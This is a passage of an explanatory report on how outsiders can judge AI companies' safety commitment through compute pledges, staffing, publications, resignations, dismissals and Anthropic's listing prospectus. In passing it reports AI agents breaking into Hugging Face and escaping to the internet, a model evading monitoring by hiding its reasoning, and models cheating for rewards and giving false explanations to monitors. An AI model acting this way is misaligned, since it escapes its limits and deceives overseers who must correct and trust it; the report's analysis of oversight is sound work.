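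OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, and requiring evidence of adequate safeguards before AI passes each of a series of thresholds. The statement gives no number for any threshold and no date. It suggests that the test for the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but the statement doesn't say whether Astra would have passed.

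OpenAI committed to publishing the perplexity of its models over time and had begun to do so. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that it called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. If every company published it regularly, outsiders might notice when one had stopped making progress in pretraining, as Anthropic says it did in November. Outsiders would probably still have missed OpenAI's August pause, because the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not track well.

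## How much do companies put into safety research?

AI companies divide their chips, staff and money between safety and other work all year round. A reliable record of that division would be strong evidence of how committed they are to safety, because a chip running a safety experiment can't train or serve a product at the same time. Outsiders have to piece the record together from executives' remarks, leaks and counts of published papers, each of which covers only part of the work.

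### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution to this problem, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power.

Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. Executives routinely refused the team's requests, even though it had far less than its promised share. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

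Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, gave no figure for what the team did receive, and disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried to dismiss Altman. Another said the team had faced it from the start. If the shortage began after the attempt to dismiss Altman, the reason may be that the team had lost its most influential defender. A shortage from the start would suggest that OpenAI announced the pledge without setting the chips aside. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

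The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce even inside the company. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, but after that it could have kept it only by counting other teams' work.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company's total then doubled every year, a team with a steady 20 units would have had 20% of the total at first, 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. A team with 5 units a year would have had less than 1% by then. The headline of Kahn's article, like much of the discussion since, leaves out "secured to date" and refers to 20% of OpenAI's computing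 power.

In CSET's terms, OpenAI's pledge tied its hands, but outsiders could not see the quarterly budgets, so they could not tell if the company broke it. OpenAI kept the credit for the pledge for ten months, until people who feared for their jobs or their shares talked to a reporter.

Altman and Brockman responded to Leike by describing an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about future ones. A change of method could justify giving Superalignment fewer chips, but OpenAI had been refusing the team's requests for months before it announced any such change.

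### The shift of 5% to 10% in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that it had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarises the interview.

Chen's figure measures only the change in the share of OpenAI's computing that goes to safety work, so it doesn't show how large that share is now. It would be 7% to 12% if it was 2% before, and 15% to 20% if it was 10%.

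Monitoring alone could account for the whole shift. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds 20% to the cost of the work it covers, and that the company has promised not to bill customers for the increase. At that rate, monitoring a quarter of OpenAI's computing would take 5% of its total, and monitoring half would take 10%. Chen said that OpenAI had begun to monitor all its training runs as well as its released models. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses. Each extension uses more computing, even if nobody starts a new research project.

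Some of this spending made up for earlier neglect. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, employees had warned executives, including Brockman, that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during training.

Monitoring is still worth paying for. To show that it works, Chen notes that the system flagged the September escape to the internet within 15 minutes. Staff took much longer to stop the agent, and more chips would not have made them faster.

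But monitoring and Superalignment address different problems. Monitoring is used to detect misbehaviour in existing models, and in OpenAI's own tests on GPT-6 Astra, a model told to hide its reasoning could often evade it. Superalignment was supposed to find methods that would still work on much more capable systems. A company could devote 10% of its computing power to monitoring and almost none to finding such methods.

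Chen also made clear there was a limit to how much OpenAI would divert. He called falling far behind the frontier a horrible strategy and said the company wanted to set a norm for the industry instead.

### Share or amount?

Suppose a company's computing power doubles in a year, while the share it gives to safety falls from 10% to 6%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 100 | 200 |
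| Share for safety | 10% | 6% |
| Amount for safety | 10 | 12 |
| Amount for everything else | 90 | 188 |

A company can truthfully announce that it has increased its safety computing by a fifth, while a critic truthfully replies that it has cut safety's share by two-fifths, if the company's total computing has doubled.

The amount spent on safety matters more than its share of the total for research whose cost doesn't depend on how many models the company trains. A team that wants to learn how a network stores information can run more experiments with 12 units than with 10. For monitoring, the share matters more. If monitoring costs 20% of whatever it covers, the original 10 units could pay to monitor 50 of the 90 units of other work, just over half. The new 12 units can pay to monitor 60 of 188, less than a third, even though the company is spending more.

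The company's use of its new chips is good evidence of its priorities. It gained 100 units and gave 2 of them to safety. That 2% reflects what the current managers wanted, whereas safety's 10% share dates from earlier decisions, perhaps by other managers.

This is also why a fast-growing company can sincerely believe it is doing more for safety every year while its safety staff feel increasingly neglected.

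### Staff

Counts of safety staff are easier to obtain than computing budgets, because former employees can recall how many of their colleagues worked on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left by August. The count is his own and depends on whom he included. Calvin French-Owen, another former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people at OpenAI were building safety systems. He said most of them worked on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and fewer on the risk of an AI that seeks power. OpenAI may have lost about half of its specialists in the safety of artificial general intelligence while hiring many people to work on practical risks.

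Team names are a poor guide to how many people work on safety research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* is about a team that OpenAI created in 2024 to promote its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, though the headline sounds like news of a cut in alignment research. The team's seven employees all moved to other teams.

OpenAI later made its safety staff harder to count by putting its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. According to The Next Web, it was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research executive. Merging the teams could also affect safety work in ways that a headcount would not measure. Safety staff may see new models sooner and have more influence on how the company trains them, but they also report to someone whom the company judges partly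 on research progress, which could make it harder for them to recommend a delay.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 would follow. A transfer is better evidence of commitment than a hire, because it takes experienced people away from work that would have improved the next model. But the number of transfers means little without the size of the technical staff. For example, 150 transfers would be 15% of a staff of 1,000 but 3% of a staff of 5,000.

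Security work also protects a company's own property, so even a competitor with no interest in safety would pay engineers to stop thieves from copying its models. Transfers to alignment are therefore stronger evidence of commitment to safety than transfers to security, but Anthropic didn't give separate figures for the two. It can also move people back without announcing it, and a second count a year later would show whether it had.

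Staff and computing power have to be measured together. OpenAI's Superalignment team still had about 25 people when the company disbanded it, which would have looked respectable by headcount alone. But the team could not carry out some of its more ambitious ideas because it lacked chips.

### Money

A dollar figure would combine chips and salaries, and auditors could check it for a listed company. American accounting rules require listed companies to report their research and development spending, but have no separate category for safety. Anthropic's stock-market listing therefore did not require it to tell investors how much of its research budget goes to safety.

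A company that volunteered a figure for its safety spending would first have to decide what to count. Suppose a company called Alder spends $1 billion a year on research. That includes $50 million for a separate safety group and $100 million for a stage of training that teaches its model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. Alder could report that safety takes 5% of its research budget or 15%, and an auditor would have no standard for rejecting either number.

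Outsiders learn even less from broader claims about spending. In February 2026 ten current and former OpenAI employees described a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Chen rejected this and said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". He may have been right, but long-term, foundational research can aim to make models more powerful rather than safer. He said one goal of this research was an automated researcher, which many people who worry about AI consider one of the most dangerous things a company could build.

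The employees also said that OpenAI researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits, and that in the months before the article, those not working on language models had often received nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Under this system, a safety team needs a senior executive's support as well as a budget, as Superalignment found after Sutskever stopped working with it.

### Published papers

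Researchers have studied publications much more thoroughly than budgets because anyone can count papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined work on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched an open database of research for terms such as "language model", and added papers and research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. They then used a language model to identify the papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit in proportion to the number of authors from each.

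They report 1,178 safety papers out of 9,439, but that total may be too high. Their table lists 6,104 academic and 2,157 corporate papers, which add up to 8,261, exactly 1,178 fewer than the reported total. Either they counted the safety papers twice, which would make safety's share 14%, or the table's totals leave them out, which would make it 12%. After adjusting for authorship, they found a share of 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities.

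These companies devoted more of their published research to safety than the universities did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each received far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did.

The companies differ greatly in how much they publish on generative AI of any kind.

| Company | Citations per paper | Total citations | Papers, adjusted for authorship |
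|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 17,709 | 64 |
| Meta | 196 | 12,584 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 8,127 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 69,453 | 969 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 11,973 | 369 |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Strauss and colleagues collected posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic but not from Meta's, so they expect to have undercounted Meta. Google DeepMind is also a far larger research organisation than Anthropic. One missing paper can change a company's position, and Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

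Corporate safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where a product may harm people once it is in use, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Universities published a little over two papers for every corporate one overall, but between six and seven to one on misinformation. No paper in the sample covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

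Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives, since a company that studies the harm its product does produces evidence that people can use to sue it. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, though readers who share that preoccupation will think the companies chose the right topics. The gap is somewhat uncertain because they found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, and would have missed a study of lonely users that didn't use those words.

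The share of a company's papers that are about safety doesn't show what share of its spending goes to safety, because some papers take two people a month and others need thousands of chips. The share also depends on what else the company publishes. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year, 16 of them on safety, then starts keeping 50 of the others secret because competitors might use them. Safety now makes up 32% of its published papers, though the company does no more safety work than before. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, so this could already be affecting such counts.

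The study also left out system cards. This is reasonable in a study of research, but it omits some of the most useful safety work these companies publish, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor.

### Research that companies keep to themselves

French-Owen wrote of OpenAI's safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published", and thought the company should release more. If that is true of other companies too, counting papers could miss most of their safety work.

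*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post labelled speculative in places, collects conflicting accounts from people who have worked at OpenAI about how much research it holds back. Leo Gao, a researcher there, wrote that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who has left, said he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. French-Owen and Gao can both be right, because French-Owen was writing mainly about engineers who stop everyday misuse, and they have less reason to write papers than Gao's colleagues.

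The post also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. A senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. This account is the most favourable of the three, but it comes from someone who worked at the company, while critics of the other two companies had mostly left.

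Some secrecy protects the public. If a company finds a way to get a rival's chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, it shouldn't publish the prompt. A method for understanding models may also help others build more powerful ones. Some researchers worry that models learn to misbehave from papers describing how AI misbehaves, so they would keep some of those papers out of training data. Publishing early results can also cause false alarms. But according to the post, most of the unpublished work probably stays unpublished because writing a good paper takes weeks, and staff under pressure to fix the next model don't have the time.

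Other motives are commercial. If only one company knows how to make a model reliable, it can charge for it, and will find it easier to comply if the law becomes stricter. A company may also have found a safeguard it considers too expensive to use. If it published the method, critics would ask why its own products lacked it.

Something similar has happened with self-driving cars. In a 2025 study that the post describes, people in the industry told researchers that their companies kept crash data private because knowledge about safety gave them a competitive edge. As a result, manufacturers had to learn from their own accidents instead of each other's.

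Keeping safety research secret would undermine Anthropic's "race to the top", in which rivals are supposed to copy good safety techniques. It could also help, because a careless company that can't borrow a rival's research would have to hire its own safety team, which would understand its models better than an outsider would. Overall, the harm seems to outweigh the benefit, since the careless company may not hire anyone and the public uses its models in the meantime.

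Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a company is withholding research out of caution or hoarding it by looking at who receives it. A company that withholds a finding because it is dangerous can still share it privately with the competitors it affects. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. From what they have made public, the agreement doesn't appear to cover techniques for making models safer, which are the findings with the most commercial value.

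### What counts as safety research?

All these measures assume that safety research can be separated from other research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard this is. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique for alignment, but it also turned language models into chatbots that people would pay for, and the profits financed more powerful models. A company could have counted all its spending on the technique as safety research, even though it would have spent the same money without caring about safety.

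Richard Ren and colleagues proposed a statistical check on such claims in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each model a single score for general capability. They then compared that score with the models' results on various safety tests and found that many were closely correlated with it.

If five models rank in the same order on a safety test as on a test of general ability, a company can raise its safety score by training a bigger model. The improvement may be real and may benefit customers, but the company gave up nothing to achieve it. Ren and colleagues argued that safety research should pursue goals clearly distinct from general improvements in capability, because companies already fund those improvements in order to compete.

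Checking whether safety scores rise with capability scores can be unfair to companies that invest in safety. If the companies with the best models also spend the most on safeguards, the two scores will rise together even though the safeguards caused the improvement in safety. Comparing versions of one model trained with and without a particular safeguard would separate its effect from that of capability, but usually only the company can run that comparison. The method also evaluates safety tests, not spending. A company could spend a great deal on a problem that would have disappeared by itself, which would waste money but not indicate bad faith.

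Outsiders can usefully ask of any safety project whether the company would have paid for it anyway. A company would pay to make a chatbot state fewer falsehoods, because customers want accuracy. It is less likely to pay to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, because few customers are asking for that. Ordinary progress did not make GPT-6 Astra easier to monitor either; it was more capable than its predecessor but harder to monitor.

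## What do resignations and staff protests reveal?

Employees know much of what outsiders have to estimate, such as how long the tests ran and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. They can lose shares, a salary and the goodwill of their next employer by speaking about it, so their complaints deserve more trust than a company's reassurances, which it can give without losing anything.

When employees give up a job or pay to make a complaint, the sacrifice shows that they believe it. How strongly the complaint counts as evidence against the company depends on what they could see and what the complaint is about. Someone may resign because they find AI itself frightening, without having seen their employer skip any precautions. That resignation is evidence about the danger of AI, but it is little evidence about the company's commitment to safety.

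### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's exit terms

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety culture had given way to product launches (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He co-led the Superalignment team and saw first-hand how often executives refused its requests for computing power. His claim about the culture of the whole company is harder to check. He had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders (Fortune, 2025), and a manager who loses an argument over priorities will naturally think the company has the wrong ones. The refused requests suggest, though, that his criticism reflected more than that disagreement.

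The same month, the public learned one reason former OpenAI employees so rarely criticised the company. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements to keep shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their total pay. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left and told Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, about it. OpenAI dropped the terms soon after she published the story.

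Until then, a former OpenAI employee's silence revealed almost nothing about their opinion of the company, because contented and angry employees had the same financial reason to sign the non-disparagement agreement. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is also a clearer signal than a resignation. Anyone who resigned could keep their shares by signing, but he was willing to give his up to speak freely.

### Coxon's warning

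The most widely read resignation post contained little evidence about how the employer behaved. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. The post had more than 115 million views within a day. Coxon, who had done the same work at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself.

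Coxon told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. He therefore gained nothing from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still held shares in OpenAI, which his post also attacked, so he had something to lose there too.

But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His most useful factual claim was that many executives and senior researchers among his colleagues choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private.

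Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him in public, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI, said that more senior employees are generally more worried. Their comments make it hard to argue that the fear was invented for investors, as some critics believe, though Axios also warned that outsiders cannot validate such statements.

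Hubinger and Marks took little risk in saying this, because their chief executive, Amodei, says similar things. Wiblin notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Hubinger's other remark was less comfortable for the company. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one.

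Coxon had also worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could compare them from the inside. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. If he is right, a company's understanding of the danger is a poor guide to how much it will slow down.

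### What did Robinson see?

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, was much better placed to judge safety practice. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, including GPT-6 Astra. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted at length by thezvi, he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care this requires. Part of his complaint concerned his own work, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quarrel with another department.

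Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could have answered simply by naming one. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to. Those practices are relevant, but they don't show whether its staff have the experience Robinson described.

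Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, conceded that point. He called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and described Robinson as a sober colleague without an ideological agenda. Because Achiam had stayed, his concession is stronger evidence than agreement from another former employee would be. He added that the old practices had worked for the models of 2025 but that the new models required better practices. Robinson also presented this need as new, so neither man accused OpenAI of years of neglect.

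Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. He thought it had become an excuse for shipping products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the approach had been a great success. Roon argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to develop much further, people found that out through iterative deployment. Both can be right, since a company learns a lot from faults it did not expect but very little from shipping ones it already knew about.

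### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account, in a report that Hindustan Times carried under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

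On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had hired to help read the agents' logs. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

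In a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in dealing with outside evaluators. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

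The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and say the company never put its reasons in writing. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni had been promoting a proposal that companies not build models whose written reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI allowed him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

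Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

The dismissals therefore resulted from a leak inquiry, but the public evidence doesn't show that any of the three leaked anything. It doesn't show retaliation either, since OpenAI would have wanted to trace a leak about its model's design regardless of who its internal critics were. Wiblin thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though all three meetings took place at once, but one inquiry can find three different breaches. OpenAI's refusal to give the three any details in writing is harder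 to defend. OpenAI said it keeps employment matters private, but Balesni had publicly invited the company to write to the three directly.

The secret in this case was also a safety matter. A design that hides more of a model's reasoning is valuable to competitors, but outside safety researchers would also want to know about it. An employee may be unable to warn outsiders without breaking confidentiality, and the company can then punish the breach while sincerely denying that it punished the employee for raising a concern. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules for what staff may tell auditors. Anthropic's rules for its own staff and METR partly do this, since they explicitly exclude model architectures.

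OpenAI had fired a researcher over an alleged leak before, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, fired in April 2024, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not done so when the Journal published its account, and it had just run a trial that placed METR's researchers inside the company. Their other fear is harder to check. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If he is right, outsiders will hear fewer complaints from OpenAI, but that won't mean staff have less to complain about.

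### Letters and anonymous warnings

Employees take less risk protesting together than alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). The letter asked only for government support in building the tools for a slowdown, though KJZZ described it as calling for the slowdown itself. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories wanted the ability to pause but did not want a pause yet.

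The letter's signatories included Pachocki and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter shows that many of the people building these models would like someone to be able to slow their development. It does not show dissent among Anthropic researchers, who risk nothing at work by signing a letter that their chief executive also signed. The number of people unwilling to sign is unknown.

In November, Mills reported on fears that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were too powerful to release safely, citing more than two dozen sources. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most advanced models for internal use.

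Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two technical reasons the sources gave. The first is that more capable models get better at earning their rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning. The second is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give false explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. The second reason is credible partly because OpenAI had already published similar findings about Astra.

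The sources' charge against the companies themselves was vaguer. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and feared they would put profit first. Like Coxon's charge, this is mainly a prediction. Anonymity protected the sources from their employers, but it also means readers can't tell whether they were senior safety researchers or employees who knew of the debate only secondhand.

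Anthropic's spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The summer's break-ins support that, because they happened during tests inside the companies. But this is an argument only against keeping a model internal, so the employees who wanted training to stop could accept it entirely.

### Who leaves, who stays and who gets counted

By June 2025 at least 10 people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked there, how many left for other reasons and how many shared the concerns but stayed.

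People who leave in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, or have just lost an argument, so their accounts may make a company look worse than it is. Those who stay may have unvested shares, friends on the team, or a sincere belief that they can do more good inside, and their silence may make the company look better than it is. These two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

Many departures also come without a public complaint. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from his job as head of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, and did not announce the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, quietly gave up the role in 2025 to work on healthcare applications, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Candela said he wanted to get back to building things. Either change could reflect a dispute over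 safety or an ordinary change of job.

A raw count is also unfair to companies that employ many safety researchers. Suppose Alder, the invented company, employs 200, and a rival employs 20 under stricter exit terms.

| In one year | Alder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 200 | 20 |
| Staff who leave over safety | 10 | 4 |
| Those who say so in public | 8 | 1 |
| Share of safety staff who leave over safety | 5% | 20% |

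A newspaper reader would see eight protests at Alder and one at its rival, although the rival's staff are four times as likely to leave over safety. A company with no safety staff would have no such resignations. This effect probably makes Anthropic look worse too. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon joined the company partly because of its reputation for safety, and a company that attracts people who care about safety will see some of them leave publicly.

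A fair comparison would start with everyone working in research and safety at several companies on the same date and follow them for two years. An outside body would ask those who left and those who stayed the same factual questions, such as whether a manager had overruled a failed test. The companies would have to waive confidentiality for those answers, and the outside body would have to protect respondents' names. Comparing safety staff with other researchers at the same company would also account for ordinary turnover, which is high because rivals recruit from one another.

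Without such a study, the detail of an allegation matters more than the number of people making it. Leike's complaint about computing power concerned his own team, and others confirmed it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he gave no specific reason for leaving. His letter may be as sincere as Leike's complaint, but it contained nothing specific that Anthropic could refute or fix.

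### Recruitment as pressure

Staff can also influence a company by threatening to leave, and potential recruits can do so by refusing to join. Wiblin argues that public criticism of AI companies has worked partly because the companies fear their employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. But staff can only object to what they know about, and Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted its draft federal bill so privately that insiders had little chance to oppose it.

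Amodei tries to use this pressure on other companies by asking recruits to tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. He writes that the same sometimes happens with customers and the media. Zvi likes the idea but worries that some recruits name a practice only to fit in.

The account is also hard to check, because Amodei refers only to a "practice X" and doesn't name the companies that became interested in it. Interest also may not lead to adoption. A candidate choosing between offers sees mostly what each company says, so a rival could win the next candidate by advertising the practice better.

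When one AI company recruits safety researchers, it can weaken the pressure for safety inside its rivals. If the researchers who care most about safety all choose Anthropic, fewer will be at other companies to object to a rushed launch. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Whatever OpenAI learned from his choice, it lost a senior safety researcher.

Employees do not always use their power to push for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which helped defeat the directors whose job was to restrain Altman. Many of the staff owned shares whose value depended on the company's growth.

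The October dismissals could help test how well recruitment works as pressure on AI companies. OpenAI knows what share of safety researchers accepted its job offers before and after 1 October. If that share fell, and the company then gave its staff written rules for speaking to outside evaluators, that would be better evidence for Amodei's theory than his own recollections.

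## Do investors and customers reward or punish a safety record?

AI companies depend on investors and customers for money. If investors and customers pay more for careful companies, even a company interested only in profit will be careful. If they instead punish delays and refusals, careful companies lose money, but their willingness to accept that loss is better evidence of commitment.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, is the most useful document on this question. In it, the company had to tell investors how safety could hurt its business.

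### Safety as an attraction and a cost

In December 2025 Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its brand and results could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. But it also acknowledged that it needs to release increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models, according to The Indian Express.

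A delay is expensive for Anthropic because its income depends on how much customers use its products, while many of its costs are fixed. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. It has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and it must pay most of that even if customers use Claude less than it expects.

Anthropic could also suffer for other companies' mistakes. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful company's reputation would then suffer from a rival's accident despite the money it had spent on its own safeguards.

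Anthropic listed its public positions on safety and regulation as a political risk. They could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa trouble for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that relays Politico's reporting. Executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. NDTV Profit reports that the company also warned about the consequences of not taking a position.

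*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei's reputation among the risks. He writes the company's best-known warnings, so a scandal about him would make those less believable too. Ordinary shareholders could do little about it, because the seven founders keep 50.1% of the general vote and a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much or too little on safety can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders.

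Risk sections are a poor guide to how likely any of this is. Investors sue over risks a company left out, but seldom over listed risks that never came true, so lawyers include as many as they can. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News that long risk sections are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's was still unusually long, taking up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

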